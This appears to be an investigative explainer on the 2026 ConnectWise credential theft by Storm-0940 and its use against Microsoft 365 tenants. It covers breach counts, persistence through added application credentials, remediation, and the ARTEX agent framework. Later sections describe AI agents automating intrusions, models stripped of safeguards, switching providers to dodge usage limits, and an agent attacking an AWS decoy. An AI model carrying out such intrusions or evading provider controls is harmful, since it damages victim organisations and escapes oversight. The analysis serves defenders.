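Infobae's headline described breaches at more than 2,250 companies, and the article's first sentence reinforced it by saying the attack "affected" that many organisations. The article reports that most attempts failed, but only further down. Someone who read only the top would think there had been more than 2,000 break-ins, which no source had reported.

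Cybernews also went beyond the evidence, though by less, in reporting Huntress's count of 300. It wrote that hackers had used the credentials to "break into" more than 300 organisations. If Huntress was counting tenants, this is defensible, because an unauthorised sign-in is a breach in the ordinary sense. But Cybernews also described those companies' secrets as at risk in its headline, and its summary listed mailboxes, files and business secrets that the application could have opened, whereas Huntress's count does not show that anyone opened them.

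Confusion over how many tenants were breached returned after November 13, when the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX that mentioned the ConnectWise attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reported that the compromise had "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants, and The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reported that it "gave access to" them. But NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) and The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) both described the figure in the same alert as attempted sign-ins.

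The FBI's own words support the weaker version. Its November 17 statement, quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), referred to "attempted authentication against more than 2,250 downstream tenants". Either two outlets made the same mistake independently or an early version of the alert was loosely worded. Their reports don't show which, because neither put the phrase in quotation marks. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) stated outright that the figure did not mean 2,250 confirmed breaches or cases of data theft.

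The FBI's alert probably does not independently confirm Microsoft's figure. The bureau gave the same number for the ConnectWise attack as Microsoft had three weeks earlier, and no published account mentions a separate FBI count. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026), a Vietnamese report on the alert, notes that the FBI drew on Microsoft's data for another of its findings, the speed of some intrusions.

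### Chosen targets and exposed customers

Microsoft's post named 14 groups of targets: aerospace and defence, automotive, chemicals, energy, financial services, government, legal, manufacturing, media, military, semiconductors, software, technology, and think tanks and non-profits. The list covers the whole campaign since September and does not describe ConnectWise's customers. Microsoft did not say how many organisations in each sector the group tried to breach or how many it breached.

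The FBI's alert has a different list, which adds healthcare and telecommunications. The alert covers everyone who had misused ARTEX since August, so these additions do not show that Storm-0940 had moved on to hospitals. IBTimes UK put hospitals in its headline, but its article said the FBI had not identified any hospital or government department as a confirmed victim.

Many organisations instead faced the October attack because somebody had once approved a ConnectWise application in their tenant. A ten-person dental practice is of little interest to a foreign intelligence service, but if its MSP had chosen Cloud Backup, the stolen credential worked there as well as at a defence contractor. There is little sign that the attackers ranked these tenants by value in the main sweep, since the sign-ins ran through them in sorted order. Huntress, quoted in ITPro, described the intruders' behaviour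 after entry as "notably indiscriminate".

Even so, the attackers may have tried only some of the tenants they could access. The shutdown of Cloud Backup cut off more than 2,300 ConnectWise partners (mostly MSPs), a separate count from the 2,250 tenants. Some partners may have used the service only to back up Google Workspace. But if the rest had even a few Microsoft 365 clients each, the credentials would have given access to several thousand tenants.

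Neither company has explained why the attackers would have targeted only some customers. They may have had an incomplete customer list, or chosen customers by a rule unknown to outsiders. Lack of time is a weaker explanation, because ConnectWise did not disable the applications until two days after the sweep that Huntress recorded.

An exposed customer has to look for the same signs of intrusion whether or not the attackers targeted it specifically. Whether it was targeted matters more for judging what the attackers wanted. The best evidence of their aims comes from organisations they mostly could not get into with the stolen credentials.

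### The attempts on 16 organisations

On October 15, the day of the main sweep, someone used the same hosting address to try to access 16 tenants in a separate wave. The tenants belonged to organisations concerned with policy, national security, trade and critical minerals such as rare earths. Most of these organisations did not use ConnectWise's products. According to Cybernews, the attempts covered Exchange, SharePoint, Teams and Entra ID, as well as Azure Resource Manager, which administrators use to control servers and other resources in Microsoft's cloud. Cloud Backup copies mail, files and directory data, so the attempts on Azure Resource Manager suggest an interest in more than the product normally handles.

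All the attempts failed, in most cases because the tenant had no ConnectWise application. If any of the 16 tenants did have it, the published reports do not explain what stopped the intruder there.

In the main sweep, the attackers may have tried tenants because they had reason to think the stolen credential would work. But they also tried it on organisations that had never installed the application. They had evidently picked these organisations for what they do, and did not check whether the credential would work. Huntress similarly concluded that the attackers had a list of specific organisations they wanted to enter.

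Their fields are also some evidence of the motive. Organisations that work on trade policy or critical minerals hold information useful to a government negotiating over either. They are less obvious targets for a criminal seeking a ransom, who would do better with companies that cannot tolerate downtime. Microsoft's 14 groups do not include trade or critical minerals by name, but such organisations could easily fall under government or under think tanks and non-profits.

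The attackers probably already had a list of organisations that interested them, and tried it once they had the credentials because another 16 attempts took almost no effort. If they had broken into ConnectWise in order to reach these 16, they would presumably have checked first which suppliers the organisations used, and found that ConnectWise was the wrong one for most of them.

The list was probably longer. Huntress could see attempts only on tenants it monitored, and its customers are mostly small and mid-sized, so it would not normally see attempts on a foreign ministry or a large defence company. Microsoft could have seen such attempts, but it has not published a comparable breakdown, and it is unclear whether its figure of 2,250 includes tenants without the application.

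### What is known about data theft

Microsoft describes data theft as Storm-0940's primary objective, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Every customer with a successful sign-in therefore has reason to worry, but that objective alone doesn't prove that the group stole data from any particular tenant.

According to Singh (2026), in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*, Microsoft cautioned that neither a successful sign-in nor "the presence of an affected application" in a tenant proves data theft. Microsoft did not say that the group had taken no data.

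The closest thing to public evidence of data access is Microsoft's finding, reported in Tom's Hardware, that the intruders carried out "Graph and directory operations" in some tenants. Graph requests can fetch mail and files, or just list an organisation's users, groups and roles. The reports do not specify which the intruders did, but Microsoft mentioned the operations alongside reconnaissance, so they more likely listed users and roles. Copying a staff directory would still be a loss of data, though far less serious than the theft of mail.

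Microsoft may know more than it has published. It was able to report, as IBTimes UK noted, that it had observed no successful sign-ins, issued access tokens, Graph requests or directory changes from the failed password guessing. It gave no such assurance about the sign-ins with ConnectWise's credentials, where it had found these kinds of activity.

Huntress found no sign of access to email or files, which is more reassuring, but this finding comes from a detailed examination of one tenant and can't be generalized to the other 161.

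The speed of the sweep does not settle the matter either. A few seconds per tenant would be too short to copy a mailbox, so the attackers may only have been checking where the credential worked. But they could have kept using each access token after the script moved on to the next tenant, or signed in again at any time before the shutdown on October 17.

The FBI's alert also covered ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which the attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. For ConnectWise, the FBI gave only the number of tenants with attempted sign-ins. A month after the attack, it either had no figure for stolen data or chose not to publish one.

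### Named victims and notifications

Microsoft, Huntress, ConnectWise and the FBI have not named any customer whose tenant the intruders entered, including the one in whose tenant the intruder tampered with Huntress's own application. News coverage up to late November does not name any either, or report any customer notifying a regulator or the public of stolen data. According to Soha, the FBI did not publish a total of breached organisations.

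This silence is weak evidence that little happened, because many of the exposed organisations are small and depend on an MSP to find out whether anyone got in. ConnectWise could not check for them. Its chief executive, Manny Rivelo, warned that the company's containment measures did not remove access intruders had already established in a customer's environment, and that each environment needed its own review, as Singh reported from Reuters. Duties to notify people often depend on whether an intruder accessed personal data, which is hard to determine without the missing records.

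Some victims may also have reported breaches privately. The FBI asked organisations to report possible compromises to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, and British organisations can report to the National Cyber Security Centre. Organisations can use either route without making a public announcement.

Soha reported that the FBI advised organisations to search their logs for ConnectWise-related activity back to at least October 1. Microsoft's paid plans keep sign-in records for 30 days, so those from October 15 were due to expire on about November 14, the day after the FBI's alert. An organisation that first learned of the attack from the FBI and had not already saved its records had about a day to find out whether it was a victim.

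## Access that outlasts the stolen credentials

After ConnectWise cancelled the stolen credentials on October 17, nobody could use them for a new sign-in. But an intruder who had already entered a tenant could have set up another way in that would still work after the cancellation. Security specialists call this persistence.

An intruder doesn't need privileged access to persist. One who sets a mailbox to forward its messages to an outside address will keep receiving the mail after losing the ability to sign in. Privileged access is control over the accounts, roles and settings that protect everyone else in the tenant. For example, a Global Administrator can reset passwords, assign roles and approve applications, and an Exchange Administrator controls the organisation's mail system.

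Intruders usually need some privilege to create the more durable kinds of persistence. In May, Microsoft (2026) described how a different group, Storm-2949, took over user accounts and tried to add a credential to an application so that it could return without those accounts. The attempt failed because the group lacked the necessary permissions. The ConnectWise applications had much wider permissions, which customers had granted for backup and administration.

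Suppose a thief uses backup supplier Larkspur's credential to enter the tenant of Alder, the invented accountancy firm. The thief makes Larkspur's application a Global Administrator, then uses that role to add a credential to Alder's payroll application. When Larkspur cancels its credential, Microsoft refuses the thief's next attempt to sign in as the backup service, but it still accepts the payroll credential, which Larkspur doesn't know about.

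Larkspur can't undo this, because it lost its own access to Alder's tenant when it cancelled the credential. Alder or its MSP has to find the payroll credential and remove it. ConnectWise warned customers on October 18 that disabling its applications "does not reverse changes previously made inside a tenant".

### What the intruders changed

Microsoft reported that in some tenants, after signing in, the attackers carried out reconnaissance, created new application credentials, and changed identities, groups and roles. Changing a group can matter as much as changing a role, because some organisations assign an administrator role to a group, and every new member then receives it. IBTimes UK described the privilege changes as attempts, so some may have failed.

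Storm-0940 usually keeps its access to cloud environments by adding credentials to existing applications, according to Microsoft's description of the group in Infosecurity Magazine. This can draw less attention than creating a new user account, because the organisation already trusts the application, which already has permissions and may sign in every day. The organisation may also depend on the application too much to switch it off.

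In the case Huntress documented in most detail, ConnectWise's Cloud Management application for Microsoft Teams became Global Administrator of a customer's tenant early on October 15. Help Net Security reported that the intruder then added credentials to two other applications, an MSP management tool and Huntress's own security platform. Both credentials were valid until 2028.

The intruder probably used the role to add the credentials. The role belonged to a ConnectWise application, so the intruder could no longer use it once ConnectWise disabled that application two days later. The new credentials did not depend on ConnectWise.

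When a program creates a secret through Microsoft Graph without specifying an expiry date, Microsoft makes it valid for two years. The intruder may have accepted that default, so the 2028 date need not reflect a long-term plan.

ConnectWise's own stolen credential was no longer valid, although Cybernews wrote under its headline that the breach had given hackers "a key that works until 2028", which could suggest otherwise. The long-lived credentials were on other applications, and a credential added to an application's identity in one tenant normally works only in that tenant. The intruder could not have used the one on Huntress's application to enter the tenants of Huntress's other customers.

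iTnews mentions the removal of only one credential, the one on Huntress's application. It is unclear whether anyone removed the credential on the MSP tool, although Huntress knew about it and presumably warned the customer. A careful intruder would probably have left a security company's application alone, since its owner was likely to notice.

The role change was also easy to notice. According to Tom's Hardware, Microsoft's security product Defender has an alert for an application that makes itself Global Administrator. A customer who didn't have Defender, or had nobody watching its alerts, could still have missed the change.

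According to ITPro, in the second tenant Huntress described, the ConnectWise application again assigned itself the Global Administrator role, and the intruders then added a secret to a small number of other applications. The main difference from the first tenant was where they put the secrets.

Two tenants is a small number compared with the 162 in which Huntress had confirmed sign-ins. Huntress monitored those tenants and knew what to look for, so it would probably have found more cases if the intruders had made these changes everywhere. This is little reassurance for organisations that nobody was monitoring.

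### Role changes that ConnectWise may have made itself

Huntress attributed the role changes in roughly 50 other organisations to ConnectWise's own automation, though they could easily have been mistaken for the same attack on a larger scale. MSPs use Cloud Management to administer users and licences, and most of the new roles were Exchange Administrator. Microsoft usually requires an application that administers Exchange unattended to hold a role of that kind, so the product may have assigned itself a role it needed.

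Huntress's main evidence was the matching software signature. Programs that contact Microsoft's systems normally identify their software, and Microsoft logs this signature. A match is useful evidence but not proof, because an intruder's program can report a false signature. ConnectWise told administrators that an event with its usual signature was not necessarily authorised. It also warned against assuming that the scripting tools seen in the attack always indicate an intruder, since legitimate administrators use some of them.

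In the hostile case and in the 50 ambiguous ones, a genuine ConnectWise application gave itself more privileges without anyone signing in. In the hostile case it took the Global Administrator role, which is much broader than the Exchange Administrator role taken in the others. A better clue to the difference is that the intruder then added credentials to applications unrelated to ConnectWise. Help Net Security reports nothing similar in the 50 organisations.

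An MSP could have reported breaches that never happened if it treated every role change as an intrusion, or left an intruder in place if it dismissed them all as maintenance. ConnectWise should be able to tell which changes were maintenance, because it knows what its automation does and when it runs, but its public notices do not mention the role changes.

If Huntress was right, the product's design also helped the attackers. Customers' logs would already have shown ConnectWise applications giving themselves administrator roles, so one more such entry was less likely to raise suspicion.

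The clean-up created more changes that could look hostile. Suppliers replace credentials after an attack, and each replacement appears in the records as a new credential. From late October, ConnectWise also asked customers to approve a new application with access to their data. In an answer published later, it told customers who had found a particular unfamiliar application in their tenants that the application's presence alone did not prove a compromise, and that they should check it before deleting anything.

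### Cutting off access and restoring the service

ConnectWise began shutting off Cloud Backup's access at about 05:00 UTC on October 17 by revoking its applications' certificates. Two hours later, it disabled seven application identities, one for Cloud Backup and six for Cloud Management. According to ITPro, it also took Cloud Management and a third service, SaaS Security, offline about eight hours after the first shutdown. ConnectWise said this was a precaution because both were integrated with Cloud Backup.

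Replacing the credentials immediately would have shortened the outage, but ConnectWise was still investigating how the attackers had obtained the old ones. If the attackers still had access to where the company stored its credentials, they could have stolen the replacements too. ConnectWise finished resetting every account and credential in the affected environment on October 19.

On October 21 Raissipour told Burke that ConnectWise would do everything possible to restore access by the end of that week. By October 24 the target had moved to Monday, October 26. ConnectWise reopened backups and restores on October 28, after Microsoft took extra time to check the new application's registration. It then restored the remaining functions in stages, listed below with the dates from its public log.

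| Date | Restored by ConnectWise |
|---|---|
| October 28 | Backups and restores for Microsoft 365 tenants that had approved the new application; migrations |
| By October 30 | The customers' self-service portal; monitoring of backups |
| November 3 | Reports on the state of backups; exports; programming interfaces for online marketplaces |
| By November 4 | SaaS Security and Cloud Automation; core notifications |
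| By November 18 | Remaining notifications; processing of bills |
| November 19 | Remaining billing functions, which completed the restoration |

Notifications were deliberately delayed because, Raissipour told Kovar, partners would otherwise have received hundreds of thousands of messages about missed backups before they had a chance to reconnect. The October notices listed Cloud Management, but the later ones list Cloud Automation instead and do not explain the change of name.

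The new application uses federated identity credentials instead of a stored secret. Microsoft issues it short-lived access tokens based on a trust relationship with another identity system. This makes a repeat of this particular theft less likely because there is no long-lasting secret to copy. But someone who took control of the trusted system might still be able to obtain tokens. The change also doesn't narrow the application's permissions, so it can still do whatever customers allow it to do.

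ConnectWise's November notices conflict on whether the investigation had ended. On November 18 the company listed the status as "Investigation complete". A day later it wrote that restoration "does not conclude the incident investigation". The later statement may mean only that customers still had to examine their own tenants, which ConnectWise also wrote in both notices.

MSPs soon had more credentials to replace. On November 24 ConnectWise announced that it was changing the keys that some partners' own programs use to connect to Cloud Backup, for example for billing. Microsoft had disclosed a cloud service vulnerability that might have exposed stored credentials. ConnectWise found no evidence of exploitation in the environments it reviewed and did not link the vulnerability to the October attack. The keys are separate from the application credentials that give Cloud Backup access to customers'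 tenants.

### What customers lost during the outage

For more than eleven days, most Cloud Backup customers could neither make new backups nor restore old ones. ConnectWise said the archives were intact, but customers couldn't reach them. If an Alder employee had deleted a client's folder on October 16, Brightwater could not have recovered it from Cloud Backup until the service returned. Raissipour told Kovar that ConnectWise first readmitted some partners who had asked for access to their archives, so they could restore their customers' data.

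The missed backups left a permanent gap, so a document created on October 18 and deleted on October 27 will not be in any Cloud Backup archive. Many such losses would have been recoverable through Microsoft, which normally keeps deleted OneDrive and SharePoint files for 93 days and permanently deleted mail for 14. This offers less protection against an intruder with administrator rights, who may be able to delete the retained copies or change the settings.

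The gap in backups could also last much longer than ConnectWise's outage, because backups did not resume in a tenant until an administrator approved the new application there. A customer who waited until the restoration was complete on November 19 had gone without backups for more than a month. On November 4 ConnectWise reported that many partners had reconnected their tenants and others had not, but it gave no numbers in that notice or later ones.

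Losing two related services, SaaS Security and Cloud Management, made the attack harder to manage. SaaS Security monitors customers' cloud services and sends alerts, so its users lost a source of warnings about suspicious changes when they most needed it. MSPs that used Cloud Management to administer users and licences had to find another way to make those changes or ask ConnectWise's support staff for help. Some customers had also backed up their Entra ID directories but could not open the earlier copies, which might have helped them spot new roles or accounts.

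MSPs had to spend time even on clients who turned out to be safe. In *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026), Robert Cioffi of Progressive Computing, an MSP in Yonkers, New York, said he began checking when he learned of the attack on October 16. His firm had used SkyKick on only a couple of projects, but he assumed it had a problem until he could show otherwise. It took several hours to establish that neither the firm nor its customers were affected. Huntress had warned the firm about one customer with a SkyKick product, but that product was a different application and was already disabled.

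### What affected customers were told to do

ConnectWise, Huntress and Microsoft gave broadly similar advice, and ConnectWise published the most detailed version. It told administrators to first save their sign-in and audit records. Microsoft deletes these after a short time, and without them an administrator who finds an unfamiliar credential may be unable to tell who added it or what else that person did. But it also told administrators not to wait for the download to finish if they urgently needed to shut out an intruder.

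Administrators then had to make sure the ConnectWise applications were disabled in each customer's tenant, because that setting is separate from ConnectWise's own control, which it had already used to disable them. Help Net Security reported that Huntress, too, advised administrators to disable the applications but not delete them. Deletion could destroy evidence of what an application had been allowed to do and of any role it had given itself. It would also not remove any credential an intruder had added elsewhere.

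Administrators had to search every application in the tenant for added credentials. In the case Huntress documented, an administrator who checked only ConnectWise's applications would have missed both credentials that mattered. Even a wider search could miss them, because the page where administrators normally review application credentials may not list outside suppliers' applications. An investigator may have to look up the identity of each of these applications separately. ConnectWise also told customers to look for unfamiliar trust relationships of the kind its new application uses, since an intruder could set one up and return without any secret.

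ConnectWise advised administrators who found an unauthorised credential to save the evidence and arrange the credential's removal with the application's owner. Removing the wrong credential could cut off a security product or the tool an MSP uses to manage the tenant. If an intruder had tampered with an MSP's tool that had access to several customers, the MSP also had to consider which other customers needed an investigation.

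An intruder who keeps an administrator role can create a new credential as soon as someone removes the old one. So can an intruder who has become the registered owner of an application, because owners can add credentials to it. ConnectWise therefore asked customers to review roles, application owners and recent application approvals, and to look for new users and changed security policies.

Administrators needed to check mailboxes separately for forwarding rules, hidden rules that move or delete messages, and new rights to read or send someone else's mail. These can expose mail even after an administrator has found every added credential. Neither Microsoft nor Huntress has publicly reported that Storm-0940 used such rules in ConnectWise customers' tenants.

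ConnectWise told customers not to limit their search to the internet addresses it had published. An intruder with a new credential could return from a different address, and the sign-in would appear under the name of the trusted application. A search that found nothing was reassuring only about the activity the records covered, and ConnectWise warned that completing its checklist did not guarantee that a tenant was unaffected.

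The last instruction was to wait before reconnecting. A customer who switched an old application back on before ConnectWise had finished resetting its credentials might have let the intruder in again, and might also have restored an administrator role that the intruder had given the application. When the service reopened on October 28, ConnectWise told customers to approve the new application and leave the old ones disabled. It also told them to check that a new backup had finished in each tenant, because approving the application did not prove that backups had resumed.

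## How much of the attack was automated

Software made nearly all of the sign-in attempts in October. That doesn't by itself show that AI was involved, because an ordinary script can also work through a list of tenants. Microsoft says AI agents carried out much of the operation, and Huntress describes its records as consistent with that. But neither has published enough to show which decisions were made by agents and which by people.

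### Scripts, agents and operators

Suppose the thief who holds backup supplier Larkspur's credential has a list of 2,000 tenants, including Alder's. A script could sign in to the first one, record whether that worked, wait three seconds and move to the next. It could also contain conditions, such as "if the sign-in succeeds, make the application an administrator". But its author has to write every step in advance. If Alder's tenant responds in a way the author didn't foresee, the script stops or repeats a request that won't work.

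An AI agent starts with a goal, such as lasting access to Alder's mail. Its language model uses the response to each request to choose the next one, so the agent can try another method if the first fails.

The operator, the person running the attack, has to pick the targets, supply the stolen credential and decide what counts as success. The operator may then approve every step the agent takes, or let it run unsupervised and read its report later.

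Real attacks often combine all three. An agent may write a script for the repetitive part, since running a language model for each of 2,000 identical sign-ins would be slow and expensive. Alder's sign-in log would then show only the script's sign-ins, and would look the same if a person had written the script.

### How ARTEX works

A Chinese developer who uses the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. Realtid's *AI-attacker mot finansbolag och banker*, citing a South Korean newspaper, gives the date as July 26 and says that on September 3 ARTEX won a competition held by the Chinese technology company Baidu, against about 150 teams. Microsoft says Storm-0940 was using it in attacks that month.

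ARTEX's operator defines which systems it may attack. One model then breaks the task into objectives that the framework can check, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* explains. A planner agent reads a shared record of the findings so far and issues short instructions. Worker agents carry these out with hacking tools and add what they find to the record. After each update, the planner decides what to do next, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, a Japanese summary of Microsoft's November analysis. This repeats until ARTEX meets the objective or reaches a limit, and a reporter agent then writes up the results.

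The planner makes ARTEX more than a script. The worker agents use ordinary tools, and the ones that come with ARTEX are mainly for examining networks and attacking web applications. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Microsoft gave password-attack tools as an example of what attackers can add. Storm-0940 therefore probably had to prepare ARTEX for password guessing, unless a worker agent wrote a suitable program on its own.

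ARTEX has no language model of its own and can use almost any, including models that people run on their own computers and versions modified to remove safeguards. Microsoft warned that, as a result, no single AI provider can restrict ARTEX's activity or see all of it, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026). If an attacker reaches one provider's usage limit, ARTEX can automatically switch to another provider.

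The developer withdrew ARTEX on October 8, after CrowdStrike linked it to attacks on South Korean banks. Goh's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* quotes the developer's announcement that the project would become closed source "given the misuse of the tool". The developer also opposed any illegal use of the software and disclaimed responsibility for it.

The withdrawal came too late to affect the ConnectWise attack. Storm-0940 already had the software and began guessing passwords two days after the withdrawal. Other developers had also copied the code, and by late November the security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants in circulation. That month a Chinese security company, ThreatBook, claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a commercial version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks, according to Help Net Security's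 *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

### What Microsoft says ARTEX did

Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 used ARTEX to speed up scanning and reconnaissance, password spraying, and the misuse of access that customers had granted to applications. Kapko quoted Microsoft as saying that in some tenants "the AI agents (on behalf of the threat actor)" then explored the directory, added credentials and changed privileged roles. This is Microsoft's most important claim about automation, because choosing the next step well matters more inside a tenant than in a long run of sign-ins.

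Microsoft wrote that ARTEX can take a penetration test from reconnaissance to data theft "with little needed human interaction", a phrase that news reports often repeated. This is weaker evidence of how much of the attack was automated, because it describes the framework's abilities, and a group could use the same framework while approving every step. The summary of Microsoft's November post more modestly describes attackers using ARTEX to "accelerate their existing workflows".

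The published account also leaves out the theft of the credentials. Microsoft describes Storm-0940 using ARTEX against ConnectWise's customers after gaining access to the company's applications. The rest of the attack depended on that theft, and nobody has said publicly whether people or agents carried it out. If people did, the most important part of the attack may have involved little automation.

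Microsoft has not named the language model behind the agents. According to The Vanguard USA, the FBI reported in its November alert that attackers' own ARTEX servers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models. The FBI was describing attackers in general, so it is only a reasonable guess that Storm-0940 used one of these models.

It is also unclear how Microsoft recognised ARTEX in this attack. The framework's tools sometimes leave distinctive traces in the requests they send, but attackers can change or remove these traces. Microsoft may have found such traces or obtained evidence from the attackers' servers. Evidence from the servers would reveal far more about how much the agents decided for themselves.

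### What Huntress saw

Huntress had described the attack as scripted before Microsoft mentioned AI. It based this on the fixed order and steady pace of the sign-ins, and on the repeated procedure in the two tenants where it saw changes.

In a later one-sentence summary of its analysis of AI's role, Huntress said its data are consistent with Microsoft's account of an AI agent: "scripted tooling, steered by an operator". This is an odd way to describe an AI agent, because an operator in security writing is normally a person, which suggests that somebody directed a set of scripts. Huntress could instead have meant that the agent was the operator, launching scripts and reacting to their results. The analysis's title, *AI, Scripts, Operator*, lists AI and the operator separately, which slightly favours a human operator.

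Under either reading, "consistent with" is much weaker than "confirms". A plain script with no AI behind it would also produce a fixed order and a steady interval. Huntress's records don't contradict Microsoft, but no one would have suspected an agent from those records alone.

The details from inside the two tenants are also ambiguous. The intruders put their new secrets in different places in each. An agent might have chosen the applications by reading what each could do, but a script could have picked them by a simple rule. In one tenant, the intruders used Huntress's own security application, which an attentive person would probably have avoided. This makes it less likely that a human directly controlled this step, but either a script or a careless agent could have made the choice.

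The timing doesn't show whether these steps were automated. In that tenant, about five minutes passed between the role change and the new credentials. A script can send such requests within seconds, but it may have had to wait for the new role to take effect. Five minutes would also be enough for an agent, or for a person with the commands ready.

This intrusion came before the main sweep and used a different ConnectWise application. It could have been a trial in which a person or an agent worked out a procedure that a script later repeated elsewhere. That would fit both Microsoft's account and Huntress's phrase, but neither company has described the intrusion as a trial.

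### Evidence that would tell an agent from a script

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, described a clearer case on December 3. One server in its network of decoys offered visitors a set of tools that had no public documentation. An intruder requested the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading it, correctly used the one that gave out fake cloud credentials, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026). The intruder then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It tried five ways of getting data out and changed its method whenever one failed.

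AWS argued that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools and would probably have made a typing mistake. A fixed script could have kept up the pace but could not have used tools its author had never seen. The timing also offered evidence, since about a quarter of the actions followed the previous one within half a second, while the longest gaps, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed strategy. Even so, AWS concluded only "with moderate confidence" that it had seen an autonomous agent, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026).

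The ConnectWise attack offered no such test. Every tenant had the same publicly documented Microsoft interface, and the stolen credentials worked the same way in each, so a competent programmer could have written the whole procedure beforehand.

The failed attempts might reveal more about whether the intruders used an agent or a fixed script. A fixed script would be unlikely to follow a failure with a request suited to that tenant's particular settings, and an agent would be unlikely to repeat the same error in hundreds of tenants without changing its approach. About two thirds of the attempts in Huntress's broader search failed, but no published account describes what the intruders tried next.

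The best evidence would be the agents' own records, which investigators have obtained in other ARTEX attacks. Between October 3 and November 5, ARTEX agents sent requests containing their working memory to Amazon decoys that posed as services giving access to language models, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The records included instructions from human operators. In one campaign, the operators told the agents to go through countries in a fixed order, prefer companies' live systems to personal projects, and grade every stolen credential. Some instructions prohibited attacks on targets in mainland China.

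In the South Korean bank attacks, CrowdStrike found open folders on the attacker's servers containing an ARTEX configuration and saved sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Such records let an investigator see what a person asked for and what the software then did. Nobody has published comparable records for Storm-0940.

### The password guessing of October 10–14

Before it used ConnectWise's credentials, Storm-0940 tried to get into other organisations by guessing passwords. From October 10 to 14, attacks from its infrastructure targeted 327 Microsoft 365 and Exchange Online accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed sign-ins and no successful ones.

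Password spraying means trying likely passwords against many accounts. Attackers usually try only a few on each, because too many failures in a row will lock an account. Storm-0940 averaged about 460 attempts per account. Tom's Hardware reported that it made more than 1,000 attempts on each of 48 accounts.

Almost 98% of the activity ended in lockouts. By default, Microsoft's system locks an account after ten wrong passwords, for a minute at first and then for longer, and refuses even the right password during a lockout. If the 98% refers to attempts on accounts that were already locked, only about 3,000 of the 151,000 attempts tested a password, or roughly nine per account over five days. In that case, a slower attack could have tested as many passwords with a tiny fraction of the traffic and much less risk of detection.

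Storm-0940 had reason to know this because it had earlier used passwords from a much slower password-spraying operation. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) describes that operation.

The episode looks more like a badly configured loop than the work of an agent that learns from failure, even though Microsoft counts it among the things ARTEX accelerated. An agent that read its results should have noticed the lockouts and changed its approach. Perhaps it did, because about 111,000 of the failures came on October 11, while the other four days averaged about 10,000 each. But a person might have slowed the program down, or it might have reached the end of a list.

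Huntress may have seen part of the same operation. The four law firms where it recorded attempts on October 13 and 14 could be among the eight organisations Microsoft mentioned, but neither company has said so. Those attempts locked only two accounts, so they were much lighter than the October 11 barrage.

### The figure of 2,900 sign-ins a minute

In its October post, Microsoft gave the same rate for two different activities. It said the password guessing peaked at 2,900 failures a minute on October 11. As quoted by The Vanguard USA, it also gave a rate of "2,900 sign-in attempts per minute" for the attack on ConnectWise's customers. Infosecurity Magazine repeated the second claim.

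The figure is plausible as a brief peak in the password guessing. That rate cannot have lasted long, because it would have produced all 111,000 of October 11's failures in about 38 minutes. The average over the full day was 77 a minute.

A rate of 2,900 a minute fits the ConnectWise sign-ins poorly. At that rate, the attackers could have tried one sign-in on each of 2,250 tenants in 47 seconds. Trying all seven of the application identities that ConnectWise later disabled in every tenant would have taken under six minutes. The sweep that Huntress timed lasted 141 minutes, from 06:13 to 08:34. If it covered all 2,250 tenants once, it averaged 16 sign-ins a minute, or about one every four seconds. That agrees with Huntress's description of sign-ins a few seconds apart, though Huntress could see only its own customers and may have missed others in between.

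Microsoft also described a burst of more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes using four application credentials, or more than 50 a minute. The table compares these speeds with that of the agent AWS observed.

| Activity | Published figures | Attempts or actions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing, peak on October 11 | 2,900 failures in a minute (Microsoft, in IBTimes UK) | 2,900 |
| Password guessing, all of October 11 | More than 111,000 failures (Microsoft, in Tom's Hardware) | 77 on average |
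| ConnectWise application sign-ins, one burst | More than 200 in under four minutes (Microsoft, in Tom's Hardware) | Just over 50 |
| ConnectWise application sign-ins, main sweep | 141 minutes (Huntress, in Help Net Security); 2,250 tenants assumed | 16 on average |
| Agent on AWS's decoy server | 94 actions in 12.7 minutes (AWS, in Computertrends) | 7 on average |

Microsoft probably reused the peak rate of the password guessing in its sentence about ConnectWise. Summaries of its November analysis give that figure only for the failed password attempts. But the application sign-ins may have reached the same speed for a few seconds, or other, faster sweeps may have come from addresses Huntress did not search for. Microsoft has not explained why the two numbers are identical.

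None of these speeds is evidence of AI. A simple program on one computer can send 2,900 requests a minute, and attackers had such programs long before language models. An agent that runs a language model before each step works much more slowly, as the AWS case illustrates. A rate that high therefore suggests that a script sent the requests, whether an agent or a person started it.

### Privileged access in under three hours

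Microsoft also reported that several attacks in the wider campaign went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. It did not say how many, or whether any of them involved ConnectWise's customers.

None of the 151,000 password-guessing sign-ins succeeded, so they can't have led to privileged access. Help Net Security's November article makes it seem that they did, because it gives the three-hour figure directly after describing them. @IT reports that in one of the fast cases, the attackers added a credential to an application and assigned the Global Administrator role. That resembles what Huntress saw, but Storm-0940 uses the method widely, so the resemblance doesn't show that the victim was a ConnectWise customer.

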